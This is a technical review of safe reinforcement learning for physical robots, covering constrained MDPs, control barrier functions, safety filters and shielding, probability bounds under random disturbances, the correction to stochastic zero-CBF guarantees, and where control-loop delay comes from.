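# Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies to Random Disturbances and Delay in Physical Systems

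## Safe policies, safety filters and the control loop

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Engineers use it to make humanoid robots walk and small drones dodge obstacles, but a robot can earn a high reward and still occasionally fall on someone. Safe reinforcement learning therefore aims for behaviour that earns reward while satisfying stated safety constraints in training, in deployment or both. Its simplest guarantees assume exact sensors and commands that take effect immediately. Physical machines have neither, and a gust, a worn brake or a late camera image can make a controller violate constraints that it always satisfied in simulation.

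The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, an assumption that delay breaks. For a cart rolling towards a wall, the state could be its distance and speed, and the action its acceleration. A policy, π, is the rule that picks an action in each state, and today it is usually a neural network.

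A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a safety cost c and a budget d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] over policies π, subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The E stands for an average over many episodes. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. Much of the later work uses this formalism, so "safe" in a paper's title often means that the policy stays within its budget on average.

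### Three meanings of "safe"

Suppose the cart runs episodes of 100 steps, with a cost of 1 for each step in which its bumper presses against the wall, no discounting, and a budget of 5. In 19 out of 20 episodes, it stops short of the wall. In the other, it rams the wall and stays pressed against it, wrecked, for the remaining 80 steps. The expected cost is 80/20 = 4, which is under budget, so the policy is safe by the CMDP's definition even though it crashes in one episode out of 20.

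A stricter definition limits the exit probability, the chance that the system leaves its safe set C within a stated time:

P(sₜ ∈ C for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.01, the cart fails the constraint because its exit probability is 0.05. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives the same reason for switching to these constraints, and adds that they are harder to handle because they depend on the tail of a distribution rather than its average. The time limit matters as much as δ. If one in a hundred ten-second episodes has an exit and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one exit in an hour is 97%.

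The two definitions are related but not equivalent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so an undiscounted budget of δ unsafe steps per episode guarantees an exit probability of at most δ. To guarantee the 1% limit this way, the cart's budget would have to shrink from 5 to 0.01. The reverse does not hold, because a cart that crashes in one episode out of two hundred and then sits at the wall for 80 steps meets the 1% limit but has an expected cost of 0.4. Discounting weakens the link further. With 500 steps and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed limit in their formula rises from 1% to about 30%. When Mestres and colleagues trained directly on the all-or-nothing signal of whether the whole episode stayed safe, learning tended to stall,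 so they went back to a smoothed cost per step in their experiments.

In the strictest sense, a safe policy never lets the system leave the safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as staying in the safe set with probability 1 over unlimited time, and argues that nothing weaker suits systems where a single failure is a catastrophe. Whether any controller can achieve this depends on the noise. For example, wind gusts with no upper limit on their strength usually make it impossible.

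### In the policy or around it

One place to put safety is the policy itself, through training. Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into a single score, which *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power grids, writes in this form:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Here J_r is the expected reward and J_c is the expected cost. The multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Training improves the policy on L while raising λ when the measured cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the cost falls below the budget. PPO-Lagrangian does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. After training, λ is no longer used, and nothing in the deployed network checks individual actions.

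The Lagrange multiplier λ can also overshoot. In the vehicle-control experiments of *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), violations drove λ up so fast that the training gradients exploded, and starting values of λ between 4 and 6 worsened tracking without much gain in safety. Those runs used a single random seed, so they are weak evidence about how often this happens. Mestres and colleagues used five seeds to train a simulated humanoid to squat, and found that PPO-Lagrangian performed about as well as their own method but was less safe. Plain PPO with a safety penalty also did about as well as their method with the right penalty weight, which differed from task to task.

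Safety can also be enforced around the policy, by a safety filter that takes the current state and the proposed action and either passes the action on or changes it. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes one that does this in real time for a race car, whatever algorithm proposes the action. Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that always keeps the system inside the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever, and changes only the actions that would take the system out of that set.

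Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL* that a policy trained with no information about its safety filter may never learn the constraint. The filter then has to stay in the loop, often solving an optimisation problem at every step. They filter actions only during training, add a safety reward, and run the resulting policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid with no filter. Oh and colleagues address the concern that filters reduce performance. They prove that with a perfect filter, the best policy for the filtered system does as well in the long run as the best safe policy, and their simulated tests had no violations during training. But a perfect filter requires knowing every state that the noise might produce next, which is doubtful on hardware. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining soft constraints in training with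 a hard filter at run time, which seems sensible as long as the filter's model is good.

### One filter decision

A filter needs a safe set, and the usual way to write one is as the set of states x where some function h(x) is at least zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems whose motion follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. They call h a control barrier function (CBF) if at every state some available action satisfies

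ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. Without noise or delay, any sufficiently smooth controller that always meets the condition keeps the system in the set. The filter chooses, among the actions that meet it, the one closest to the policy's proposal.

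Digital controllers act in steps, so Yang and colleagues also give a discrete version, in which h at the next step must be at least ρ times its current value, for a chosen ρ between 0 and 1.

Take the cart again, 1.5 m from the wall and rolling towards it at 2 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Distance alone makes a poor h. At 10 cm and 2 m/s the distance is still positive, and no braking can prevent the crash. Subtracting the stopping distance repairs this:

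h = distance − speed²/4.

Ames and colleagues simulate an evasive manoeuvre from the current state and take the smallest clearance along the way as h. For the cart, h = 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 m. If the controller acts every 0.1 s with ρ = 0.8, h must be at least 0.40 m at the next step. The policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². This would put the cart 1.295 m from the wall at 2.1 m/s and reduce h to 0.19 m, so the filter rejects the action. Coasting would give 0.30 m, which is also too little. The filter therefore sends the motors the gentlest braking command that meets the condition, about 0.98 m/s².

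A filter built on a backup controller would have let the policy accelerate. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a backup policy as one that brings the system from a surrounding region into a known safe resting set within a fixed time, without leaving the safe set on the way, and then keeps it there. For the cart, the backup policy is full braking to a standstill. Model predictive shielding, one of the methods the paper reviews, simulates one step of the policy's action followed by the backup, and accepts the action if the whole path is safe. Here the cart could still stop 19 cm short of the wall, so the filter accepts the action. If the policy outputs the same acceleration at the next step, the simulated cart ends up 13 cm past the wall's surface, so the filter rejects the action and applies full braking, and the cart stops 19 cm short of the wall.

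So the CBF filter stepped in earlier and more gently than the backup filter. Kim and colleagues note that the backup filter, which checks whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, may override a policy that was about to turn away by itself. Gatekeeper, another method in their review, reduces this problem by searching for the longest stretch of the policy's own behaviour that still leaves time for the backup.

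In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a formal safety specification and a coarse, finite model of the environment. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice or correct the choice afterwards. The computation treats control as a game in which the environment makes the most harmful move the model permits, and keeps only actions from which the controller can still avoid every unsafe state. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the danger is apparent.

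Such models get large. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) simulated two cars at an intersection, with positions in 2 m steps up to 100 m and speeds in 1 m/s steps up to 20 m/s. These positions and speeds alone give about 1.1 million combinations. To account for the difference between this grid and continuous motion, they overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking. Shields can also allow some probability of a safety violation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes shields with adjustable probability thresholds for a grid world with slippery ground beside lava.

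### The control cycle, and what disturbs it

On a machine, the filter's decision is one stage in a cycle that repeats many times a second. Sensors take measurements, an estimator turns them into a best guess of the state, the policy computes an action from that guess, the filter checks the action, and the actuators carry it out. The filter usually has no better information about the state than the policy does, so a wrong estimate can cause errors in both. In *SEO* (2023), a framework for neural controllers on small on-board computers, the filter evaluates its safety function on state estimates before passing corrected commands to the control unit.

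Mestres and colleagues run their humanoid policy at 50 Hz, or one action every 20 milliseconds, and their drone policy at 100 Hz. The humanoid policy outputs target joint positions, and a simpler low-level controller moves the joints toward them. Between updates, a typical digital controller holds its last command even if conditions change.

Every stage of the control loop can add delay. Measurements take time to arrive; the estimator, policy and filter take time to run; and motors take time to respond. The total delay determines how old the information behind an action is when the action takes effect. In the backup example, if braking had taken effect one step later, after another 0.1 s of acceleration, it would not have prevented the crash.

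Noise enters at sensing, at actuation and in the motion itself. For the discrete system this comes to

xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, uₖ + eₖ; θ) + wₖ, yₖ = xₖ + nₖ,

where y is the measurement and θ stands for physical constants such as mass and friction.

The term w is process noise, such as random pushes from bumps in the floor or gusts of wind. Sensor noise, n, affects the controller's measurements of the motion rather than the motion itself. If the cart's speed sensor shows 1.9 m/s when the true speed is 2 m/s, the filter overestimates h by almost 10 cm. Actuator noise, e, is a difference between the commanded and delivered actions that varies randomly from step to step.

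A fixed parameter error, meaning a wrong value of θ in the model, does not average out. Suppose the cart's braking falls short by 0.4 m/s² at every step. After one second the speed is off by 0.4 m/s, whereas independent random errors of the same typical size would leave it off by about 0.13 m/s. The same shortfall makes the backup filter's first decision unsafe. The filter let the cart reach 2.1 m/s at 1.295 m from the wall, but braking at 1.6 m/s², the cart needs 1.38 m to stop.

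A worst-case disturbance model limits the size of the disturbance without assigning probabilities, and the controller has to handle anything within that limit. Cano Córdoba and colleagues model the other car at the intersection this way. Guarantees that a system will never become unsafe usually depend on such a limit, and they no longer hold when the real disturbance exceeds it. According to Ames and colleagues, a controller that meets the CBF condition also drives the system back into the safe set if noise or model error pushes it out. This recovery is much less useful when the edge of the set is a wall than when it is a lane marking.

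Training for real machines often mixes several of these kinds. Mestres and colleagues use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics so that the policy trains on many versions of the machine. For the humanoid, they randomised pushes on the body, contact friction, and errors in the joint encoders and in the estimated centre of mass. For the drone, they randomised velocity disturbances, the thrust coefficient, drag, and delays in the commands and in the low-level controller's feedback. Unlike the simulated drone, a real drone has a single thrust coefficient, so a bad value would affect every flight.

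## What can be guaranteed under random disturbances

A machine can be guaranteed never to leave its safe set only if the disturbances have a known limit and the actuators are strong enough to overcome them. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so for a machine with limited actuators, the most that can generally be guaranteed is an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a stated time.

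### Planning for the worst case

Suppose wind can push the cart from the previous section towards the wall with up to 0.4 m/s². The brakes deliver 2 m/s², so in the strongest wind the cart slows at only 1.6 m/s², and the safe set has to allow for a longer stopping distance:

h = distance − speed²/3.2.

If h = 0 and the cart brakes fully in the strongest wind, its stopping distance shrinks as fast as its distance to the wall, so h stays at zero. In any weaker wind, h rises. The cart can therefore stay in the set where h ≥ 0 forever, however the wind varies. Control theorists call such a set robust controlled-invariant.

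Guaranteeing safety in wind requires the cart to move more slowly. At 1.5 m from the wall, it could safely travel at 2.45 m/s if there were never any wind. If there might be wind, it has to keep to 2.19 m/s, even on calm days. With a wind limit of 1.5 m/s², the safe speed falls to 1.22 m/s, half the speed without wind. With a limit of 2 m/s², no forward speed is safe, because the wind could cancel the braking.

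The set is hard to find for machines more complicated than the cart. Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety on the Fly* that standard grid-based solvers only handle systems with fewer than five state dimensions, and a quadcopter model usually has about twelve. Their robust policy CBF uses simulation instead. The user picks a "design policy", such as one that brings the vehicle to rest. At run time, the program samples disturbance sequences within the known limits, simulates the design policy under each one, and estimates how badly the vehicle could violate its constraints from the current state. The robust set contains the states from which even the worst outcome is safe.

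Knoedler and colleagues prove that, without disturbances, a finite simulation is enough if the worst moment always falls within it. But a finite sample of disturbance sequences can miss the worst one, so the filter on the vehicle uses an approximate CBF. On a real quadcopter, they treated errors in their model of the vehicle as disturbances, and the robust filter outperformed the same filter built without disturbances. A worst-case limit suits model errors because the limit holds even if they don't average out.

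Worst-case designs may be too cautious, as the same paper acknowledges. One example, from *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024), is the system xₖ₊₁ = 0.99xₖ + dₖ, where each dₖ is a random number between −1 and 1, and h is x itself. In the worst case, every dₖ is −1, which takes x from 0 to −63 in 100 steps. If the draws are independent and uniform, though, x has a standard deviation of only 3.8 after 100 steps, so designing for the worst case requires a margin more than 16 times as large as the typical error.

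### Why Gaussian noise rules out a permanent guarantee

Cosner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system whose next state is the controller's action plus a Gaussian disturbance of standard deviation 1, and which must stay between −1 and 1. Even with the best action, which is always zero, the system has about a 32% probability of leaving the safe set at each step, so its chance of staying in it for ten steps is about 2%.

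A more realistic system fails less often, but the same argument applies. If the safe set is bounded, the actuators are limited and the noise doesn't fade near the set's edge, then from every safe state the next disturbance has at least some fixed probability p > 0 of pushing the system out, whatever the controller does. The probability of staying safe for K steps is then at most (1 − p)^K, which goes to zero as K grows. If p is one in a million and the controller makes ten decisions a second, this bound falls to one half in about 19 hours. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) restricts its guarantee to a finite number of steps for this reason.

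One exception is a drone with unlimited space, which can keep flying further from an obstacle so that its chance of hitting it shrinks fast enough to keep the total chance of a collision small. Real gusts also have limited strength, but this only helps if the actuators can overcome the strongest gusts, and the Gaussian model is often a reasonable description of disturbances below that limit.

### A bound on the exit probability

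A controller can still limit the exit probability over K steps without knowing the full distribution of the noise. Suppose h never exceeds some value M, and at every step the controller picks an action for which the expected next value of h is at least α times its present value:

E[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ α h(xₖ), with α between 0 and 1.

This is the discrete CBF condition from the previous section, with α in place of ρ and an expected value in place of an exact prediction.

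The proof uses martingales, which are random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. In a supermartingale, the expected next value is the same or lower. Ville's inequality limits the probability that a supermartingale that never goes below zero will ever rise above a given level. For example, if a gambler starts with £1, can't go into debt and never plays a game that favours them, their chance of ever holding more than £10 is at most one in ten.

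To use this, Cosner and colleagues define a process that rises as the system gets closer to danger:

Wₖ = Mα^(−K) − α^(−k) h(xₖ).

W is never negative during the K steps, because h ≤ M and α^(−k) ≤ α^(−K). Its expected next value is never higher than its present value, because the expected h shrinks by at most a factor of α per step and the term α^(−k) grows by exactly 1/α. If the system leaves the safe set, h is negative and W exceeds Mα^(−K). By Ville's inequality, the chance of this is at most W₀ divided by Mα^(−K), which gives

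exit probability over K steps ≤ 1 − (h(x₀)/M) α^K.

For a system that starts at 90% of the maximum (h(x₀)/M = 0.9) with α = 0.999, the exit probability is at most 0.19 over 100 steps and at most 0.67 over 1,000 steps. The humanoid takes 50 actions per second, so these periods last 2 and 20 seconds. The bound is loose even at zero steps, where it gives 0.10 although the system is certainly still inside the safe set. It also covers only the moments when the controller acts, and the system could leave the safe set and return between them.

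If the safe set is bounded, noise prevents the designer from setting α to 1. Where h is at its maximum, any disturbance that changes h lowers it, so the expected next value is lower whatever the controller does. Noise can also lower the expected value elsewhere. If the cart's speed varies randomly by 0.1 m/s around an unchanged average, its expected h (with the original formula, distance minus speed²/4) drops by 0.0025 m because h depends on the square of the speed.

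An older version of the bound requires only that the expected h fall by at most a constant c per step, and gives an exit probability of at most 1 − (h(x₀) − cK)/M. With c = 0.001M, the bound for the example above is 0.20 for 100 steps, but for 1,000 steps it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, show that letting the permitted fall depend on the state never makes the bound worse and often improves it. They also automate the search for a barrier, using a program that looks for a polynomial whose required inequalities can all be written as sums of squares, which can't be negative. Higher-degree polynomials tend to give tighter bounds but take longer to compute.

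### Tighter bounds, and what they assume

The bound above doesn't depend directly on the size of the noise, so halving the noise doesn't change the bound unless it also allows a larger α. The bound also requires h to have a maximum, so it doesn't apply when h is the distance to an obstacle in open space.

Cosner and colleagues use Freedman's inequality to remove both problems. They assume that h never ends up more than b below its expected next value, and that the variance of h from one step to the next is at most σ². Then

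exit probability over K steps ≤ H(α^K h(x₀)/b, σ√K/b), where H(λ, ξ) = (ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) e^λ.

If we scale the earlier example so that M = 1 and take b = 0.05 and σ = 0.02, the bound for 100 steps falls from 19% to 0.17%. If σ is 0.01, it falls to about 6 in 100 million.

Over longer periods, Freedman's inequality can give a worse bound than the simpler method. For 1,000 steps with σ = 0.02, it gives 0.87, compared with 0.67 from the simpler bound. Cosner and colleagues prove that their bound is at least as tight when α^K h(x₀) b ≥ σ²K and α^K h(x₀) is far enough below M. The example barely meets the first condition at 100 steps and falls far short of it at 1,000. A designer can calculate both bounds and use the smaller one, provided the assumptions of both hold.

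The tighter bound requires a limit b on how far h can fall in one step. No such limit exists if h is a distance and the noise is Gaussian, because h can then fall by any amount. The noise must therefore be both random and limited. Worst-case designs also exist for this kind of noise, but they use the limit differently. In the system with uniform draws between −1 and 1, the worst case after 100 steps was −63, while a version of the Freedman bound gives a chance of no more than 0.4% that h falls below −40 at any time in those steps.

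Cosner and colleagues tested their bound on a simplified model of a walking robot that takes three steps a second and has to avoid a round obstacle. They ran 5,000 simulated trials and left hardware tests to future work.

For Gaussian noise, *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) allows the process W, which is a straight-line function of h above, to be a curved one. One simple choice is the square of M − h. In the running example with σ = 0.02, it lowers the 100-step bound from 0.19 to about 0.10, using only the variance and no limit on single disturbances. The paper also derives conditions for safe sets in which h has no maximum, provided h is linear or quadratic and the controller knows the covariance of the noise.

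### The correction to stochastic zero-CBFs

For several years, the literature on continuous-time systems contained a much stronger claim. These papers usually model noise as Brownian motion, W, a path that makes independent Gaussian moves over every interval of time, however short. The system then follows

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ(x) dW.

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, presented two kinds of barrier. A zero-CBF is a function h that reaches zero at the edge of the safe set, as in the examples so far. The expected rate of change of h must be at least −h. A reciprocal CBF is a function B, such as 1/h, that goes to infinity at the edge, and its condition limits how fast the expected value of B may grow. Clark stated that a controller that always meets either condition keeps the system safe for all time with probability one.

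The almost-sure safety guarantee does not hold for zero-CBFs. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) pointed out that the theorem claiming this guarantee contradicted another published result, and gave an example in which the system could leave the safe set. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gave a simpler counterexample and found the error in the proof.

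The counterexample is Brownian motion with no controller, dx = dW, where the safe set is x ≥ 0 and h = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h everywhere in the set, so h meets the condition. The theorem would therefore imply that Brownian motion starting in the set never becomes negative. But its position at any later time is Gaussian, centred on the starting point. If it starts at x = 1, the chance that it goes below zero is 32% within one unit of time and 92% within 100.

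The condition restricts only the average motion of h. This is enough without noise, because h then follows its average exactly, but noise can push h across the edge even when its average rate there is zero.

The error in the proof is that its induction doesn't cover all of time. Clark chose a level θ of h, divided time at the moments when h crosses θ, and compared h with a second process on each successive interval. This works if the crossing times go to infinity, so that the intervals together cover every moment. So and colleagues show that with Brownian motion they don't, because once the path reaches θ, each crossing is followed immediately by another. All the crossing times after the starting time therefore coincide, the intervals between them have zero length, and the induction never gets past that moment.

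Clark had used the same argument for reciprocal barriers. So and colleagues could neither repair the argument nor find a counterexample, but they proved the result another way. They bound B from above with a simpler process, using Tanaka's formula, which handles repeated crossings without counting them individually. They then show that the probability that this process exceeds a given value within a fixed time approaches zero as that value rises. The system can exit only if B becomes infinite, so it exits with probability zero.

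This lets them write a corrected condition for h:

μ − s²/h ≥ −h² α₃(h),

where μ is the expected rate of change of h, s is the size of the random part of its motion, and α₃ is an increasing function with α₃(0) = 0. The new term is s²/h, and it goes to infinity as h approaches zero. If the noise still moves h at the edge, the controller has to push the system away from the edge with unlimited force.

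In *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed how noise affects a controller that must keep the system dx = (x + u) dt + σ dW below x = 1. Without noise, the reciprocal condition only requires the action u to be about −1 near the edge, but noise adds a required push proportional to σ²/h, where h is the distance from the edge. If σ = 0.1 and the added push equals σ²/h, its size is 1 at a distance of 0.01 and 100 at a distance of 0.0001.

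A push that grows without limit near the edge can still fail to guarantee safety if it grows too slowly. In the case that So and colleagues consider, the push μ and the noise s satisfy μ/s² = γ/h^p, where h is zero at the edge. If p is less than 1 and the noise doesn't fade, the system has some chance of reaching the edge. If p is greater than 1, or equals 1 with γ at least ½, it never does. For example, under constant noise, a push of 1/√h becomes infinite at the edge, but the system can still reach it.

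No motor can meet this condition all the way to the edge of the safe set, because every motor has a maximum force. These proofs also assume that the controller reacts continuously, which a digital controller can't do. An engineer therefore can't promise that a real robot under Brownian noise will stay safe with probability one, even though the mathematical model does. Nishimura and Hoshino describe another practical drawback of reciprocal barriers, which are undefined outside the safe set. If a modelling or measurement error puts the system slightly outside, the controller has no rule for bringing it back.

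Papers that relied on the zero-CBF theorem need a different guarantee, and So and colleagues cite five of them. The zero-CBF condition can still limit the exit probability over a finite time. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter condition, corresponding to α = 1 in the discrete bound, that doesn't allow the expected value of h to fall at all. It needs much less force than a reciprocal barrier but doesn't guarantee safety with probability one. No action can meet this condition at a peak of h where noise acts.

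### Probabilistic CBFs

The martingale bounds start from the average of h. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, start from the probability of a bad step. Their condition is that, from every safe state, some action satisfies

P(h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ α h(xₖ)) ≥ 1 − p.

If the controller always chooses such an action, the system stays safe for one step with probability at least 1 − p, and for K steps with probability at least (1 − p)^K. Limiting the exit probability to 1% over 1,000 steps requires p to be about 1 in 100,000. The controller design therefore requires either detailed knowledge of rare disturbances or a very large margin.

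Mestres and colleagues give four ways to check the condition without knowing the whole distribution. All concern the surplus, h(xₖ₊₁) − αh(xₖ), which should be positive.

- Markov's inequality uses the average surplus and its largest possible value. The average has to be at least 1 − p times the largest value, so with p = 0.1 the average outcome must be 90% as good as the best one.
- Cantelli's inequality uses the average and the variance. With p = 0.1, the average has to be at least 3 standard deviations above zero. With p at 1 in 100,000, it has to be 316 standard deviations above zero, whereas 4.3 would do if the surplus were known to be Gaussian.
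- Hoeffding's inequality replaces the true average with an average over recorded disturbances, plus an allowance for sampling error. It requires limits on the surplus and on the terms that make it up.
- The scenario approach also uses recorded disturbances. The controller picks an action that would have been safe under every one of them. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the surplus has to be a concave function of the action.

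The guarantees based on recorded data have a confidence level in addition to p, because the recording might be unrepresentative. In their simulations, Mestres and colleagues used p = 0.1 and 99% confidence at each step, which comes to 80% confidence over 20 steps. With these values, the scenario approach needed 113 recorded disturbances. The required number grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so a p of 1 in 100,000 would require about 1.1 million. Each recorded disturbance adds a constraint to the problem that the filter solves at every step.

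The simulated robot walked along a corridor one metre wide while Gaussian noise pushed it sideways. For each method, the table gives the average computing time per decision and the smallest noise level (standard deviation per step) at which the method could no longer find an action that met its condition. The last row shows an earlier filter based on the martingale approach.

| Method | What it uses | Time per decision | Noise level at which it fails |
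|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Average, upper limit | 3.5 ms | 0.03 m |
| Cantelli | Average, variance | 3.8 ms | 0.16 m |
| Hoeffding | 3,252 samples, limits | 3.9 ms | 0.13 m |
| Scenario | 113 samples | 80 ms | 0.21 m |
| Martingale | Average | 3.5 ms | 0.25 m |

The methods with fewer safety violations generally ran out of permitted actions at lower noise levels. The martingale filter tolerated the most noise but missed the safety target that the other four met. That target was lenient, because with p = 0.1 the guarantee over 20 steps allows an exit probability of up to 88%. The four new methods had far fewer unsafe runs than that, so their conditions were much stricter than necessary. The scenario filter was also too slow, taking 80 ms per decision for a policy that acts every 20 ms.

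Mestres and colleagues then tested the Hoeffding version on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree GO2, crossing a slippery ramp that sloped to one side. They measured the disturbances from 5,000 recorded steps on the course. The robot consistently left the safe set both with no filter and with an ordinary CBF filter that assumed no disturbance. With the new filter, it stayed safe in four runs out of five. Five runs are too few to measure a probability, since a true success rate of 30% or 99% could plausibly produce the same result. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling randomness, because the slope pushed the robot steadily to one side, and an ordinary filter that knew the average push might also have done much better.

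An alternative that accounts for the severity of failures is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. A filter based on CVaR requires the average of h over those cases to be high enough, so a small chance of a very deep violation counts for more than the same chance of a slight one. For Gaussian noise, the 10% CVaR lies 1.76 standard deviations below the mean, while the 10% cut-off used by a probabilistic CBF lies 1.28 below. Mestres and colleagues say that CVaR controllers can be quite conservative in practice and are practical to compute only for a small class of systems and constraints. The extra caution may be justified for a robot arm near a person, where the speed of a collision matters as much as its probability.

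### When the noise model is learned

Each of these guarantees depends on an assumed limit, average or variance of the noise, or on a set of noise recordings assumed to be representative. They also require that the controller has the current state. Delay makes this impossible, a problem that delay-aware CBFs are meant to work around.

Underestimating the noise can make the bound on the exit probability much too low. In the Freedman example, σ = 0.02 gave a bound of 0.17% over 100 steps. If the true value is 0.04, the same inequality gives 15%. However, Cosner and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds if the noise has a different distribution, as long as the two limits still hold.

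The data-based guarantees of Mestres and colleagues assume that the recorded disturbances are independent and come from the same distribution the robot will meet later, regardless of its state or the time. Wind often violates independence because a gust lasts for many control steps, and a new floor surface often changes the distribution. A policy that the filter has slowed down may also visit different states from those in the recordings.

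In reinforcement learning, the model of the machine's motion is often itself learned from data. Curi and colleagues build a safety filter for this case. Their model gives a prediction μ(x, u) for each state and action and an error estimate σ(x, u), and they consider every possible machine whose true behaviour f lies within the band

|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ βσ(x, u).

The backup policy is trained against an imaginary opponent that chooses the most harmful behaviour inside the band. The filter then searches for the action closest to the original policy's proposal that would still let the backup policy keep the system safe under the worst behaviour in the band. The method was demonstrated in simulation.

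The guarantee requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ_f the machine's true behaviour lies inside the band for all states and actions at once. If the filter's own failure probability is δ, the total failure probability can be as high as δ + δ_f. A designer can check the band against data from states the machine has visited, but the assumption also covers unvisited states, where the error estimate σ(x, u) is hardest to verify. If the true behaviour lies outside the band there, the filter may certify an unsafe action. More data usually narrows the band and makes the filter less cautious, but this helps only if the band still contains the true behaviour.

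## Where delay comes from and what information it removes

With delay, a controller receives an older state of the machine and has to estimate the current one. It can calculate the current state exactly if the machine moves predictably, but not if random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, have affected the machine since the reading. The old reading doesn't show what those disturbances did.

### The parts of a delay

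*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides delay into observation delay from sensing, inference delay from computing, and execution delay from actuation. If the policy runs on a separate computer, sending data over the network adds to the observation and execution delays. Only the total delay matters for choosing actions. For groups of robots, Alves Neto also counts the delay in messages between robots, which leaves each one reacting to its neighbours' old positions.

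A digital controller can change its command only at fixed moments, so *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) rounds the total delay up to a whole number of control steps. On a robot that acts every 33 ms, a delay of 80 ms is about 2.4 steps and counts as three.

Delay is different from the sampling interval, the time between one measurement and the next. A camera that takes 100 pictures a second has a sampling interval of 10 ms, but if each picture takes 200 ms to process, the controller's newest picture is always at least 200 ms old. A faster camera would barely change this. Jitter, the variation in delay from step to step, is a separate problem. A steady delay of 200 ms has no jitter, and a controller can plan around it.

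When a reading is lost, the controller's newest information gets one step older at every step until another reading arrives. Losses also slow learning, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) explains. A program that learns how a machine moves from one step to the next needs readings from two consecutive steps. If each reading has an independent 50% chance of arriving, only a quarter of these pairs are complete.

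According to *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026), a late reward mainly affects training. However, a reward that arrives before the matching observation can reveal information early. If the cart's position readings are late but its safety cost isn't, a cost of 1 shows that the bumper is already against the wall. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) avoids this by delaying the reward as much as the observation.

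On robots controlled by large neural networks, computation can be a large part of the delay. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The table gives how long three VLAs take to respond to an observation on different graphics processors.

| Model | Processor | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | RTX 4090 | 80 ms |
| π0.5 | RTX 3080 | 221 ms |
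| π0.5 | RTX 4060 | 303 ms |
| X-VLA | RTX 4090 | 114 ms |
| X-VLA | RTX 4060 | 400 ms |
| OpenVLA | A100 | 321 ms at best |

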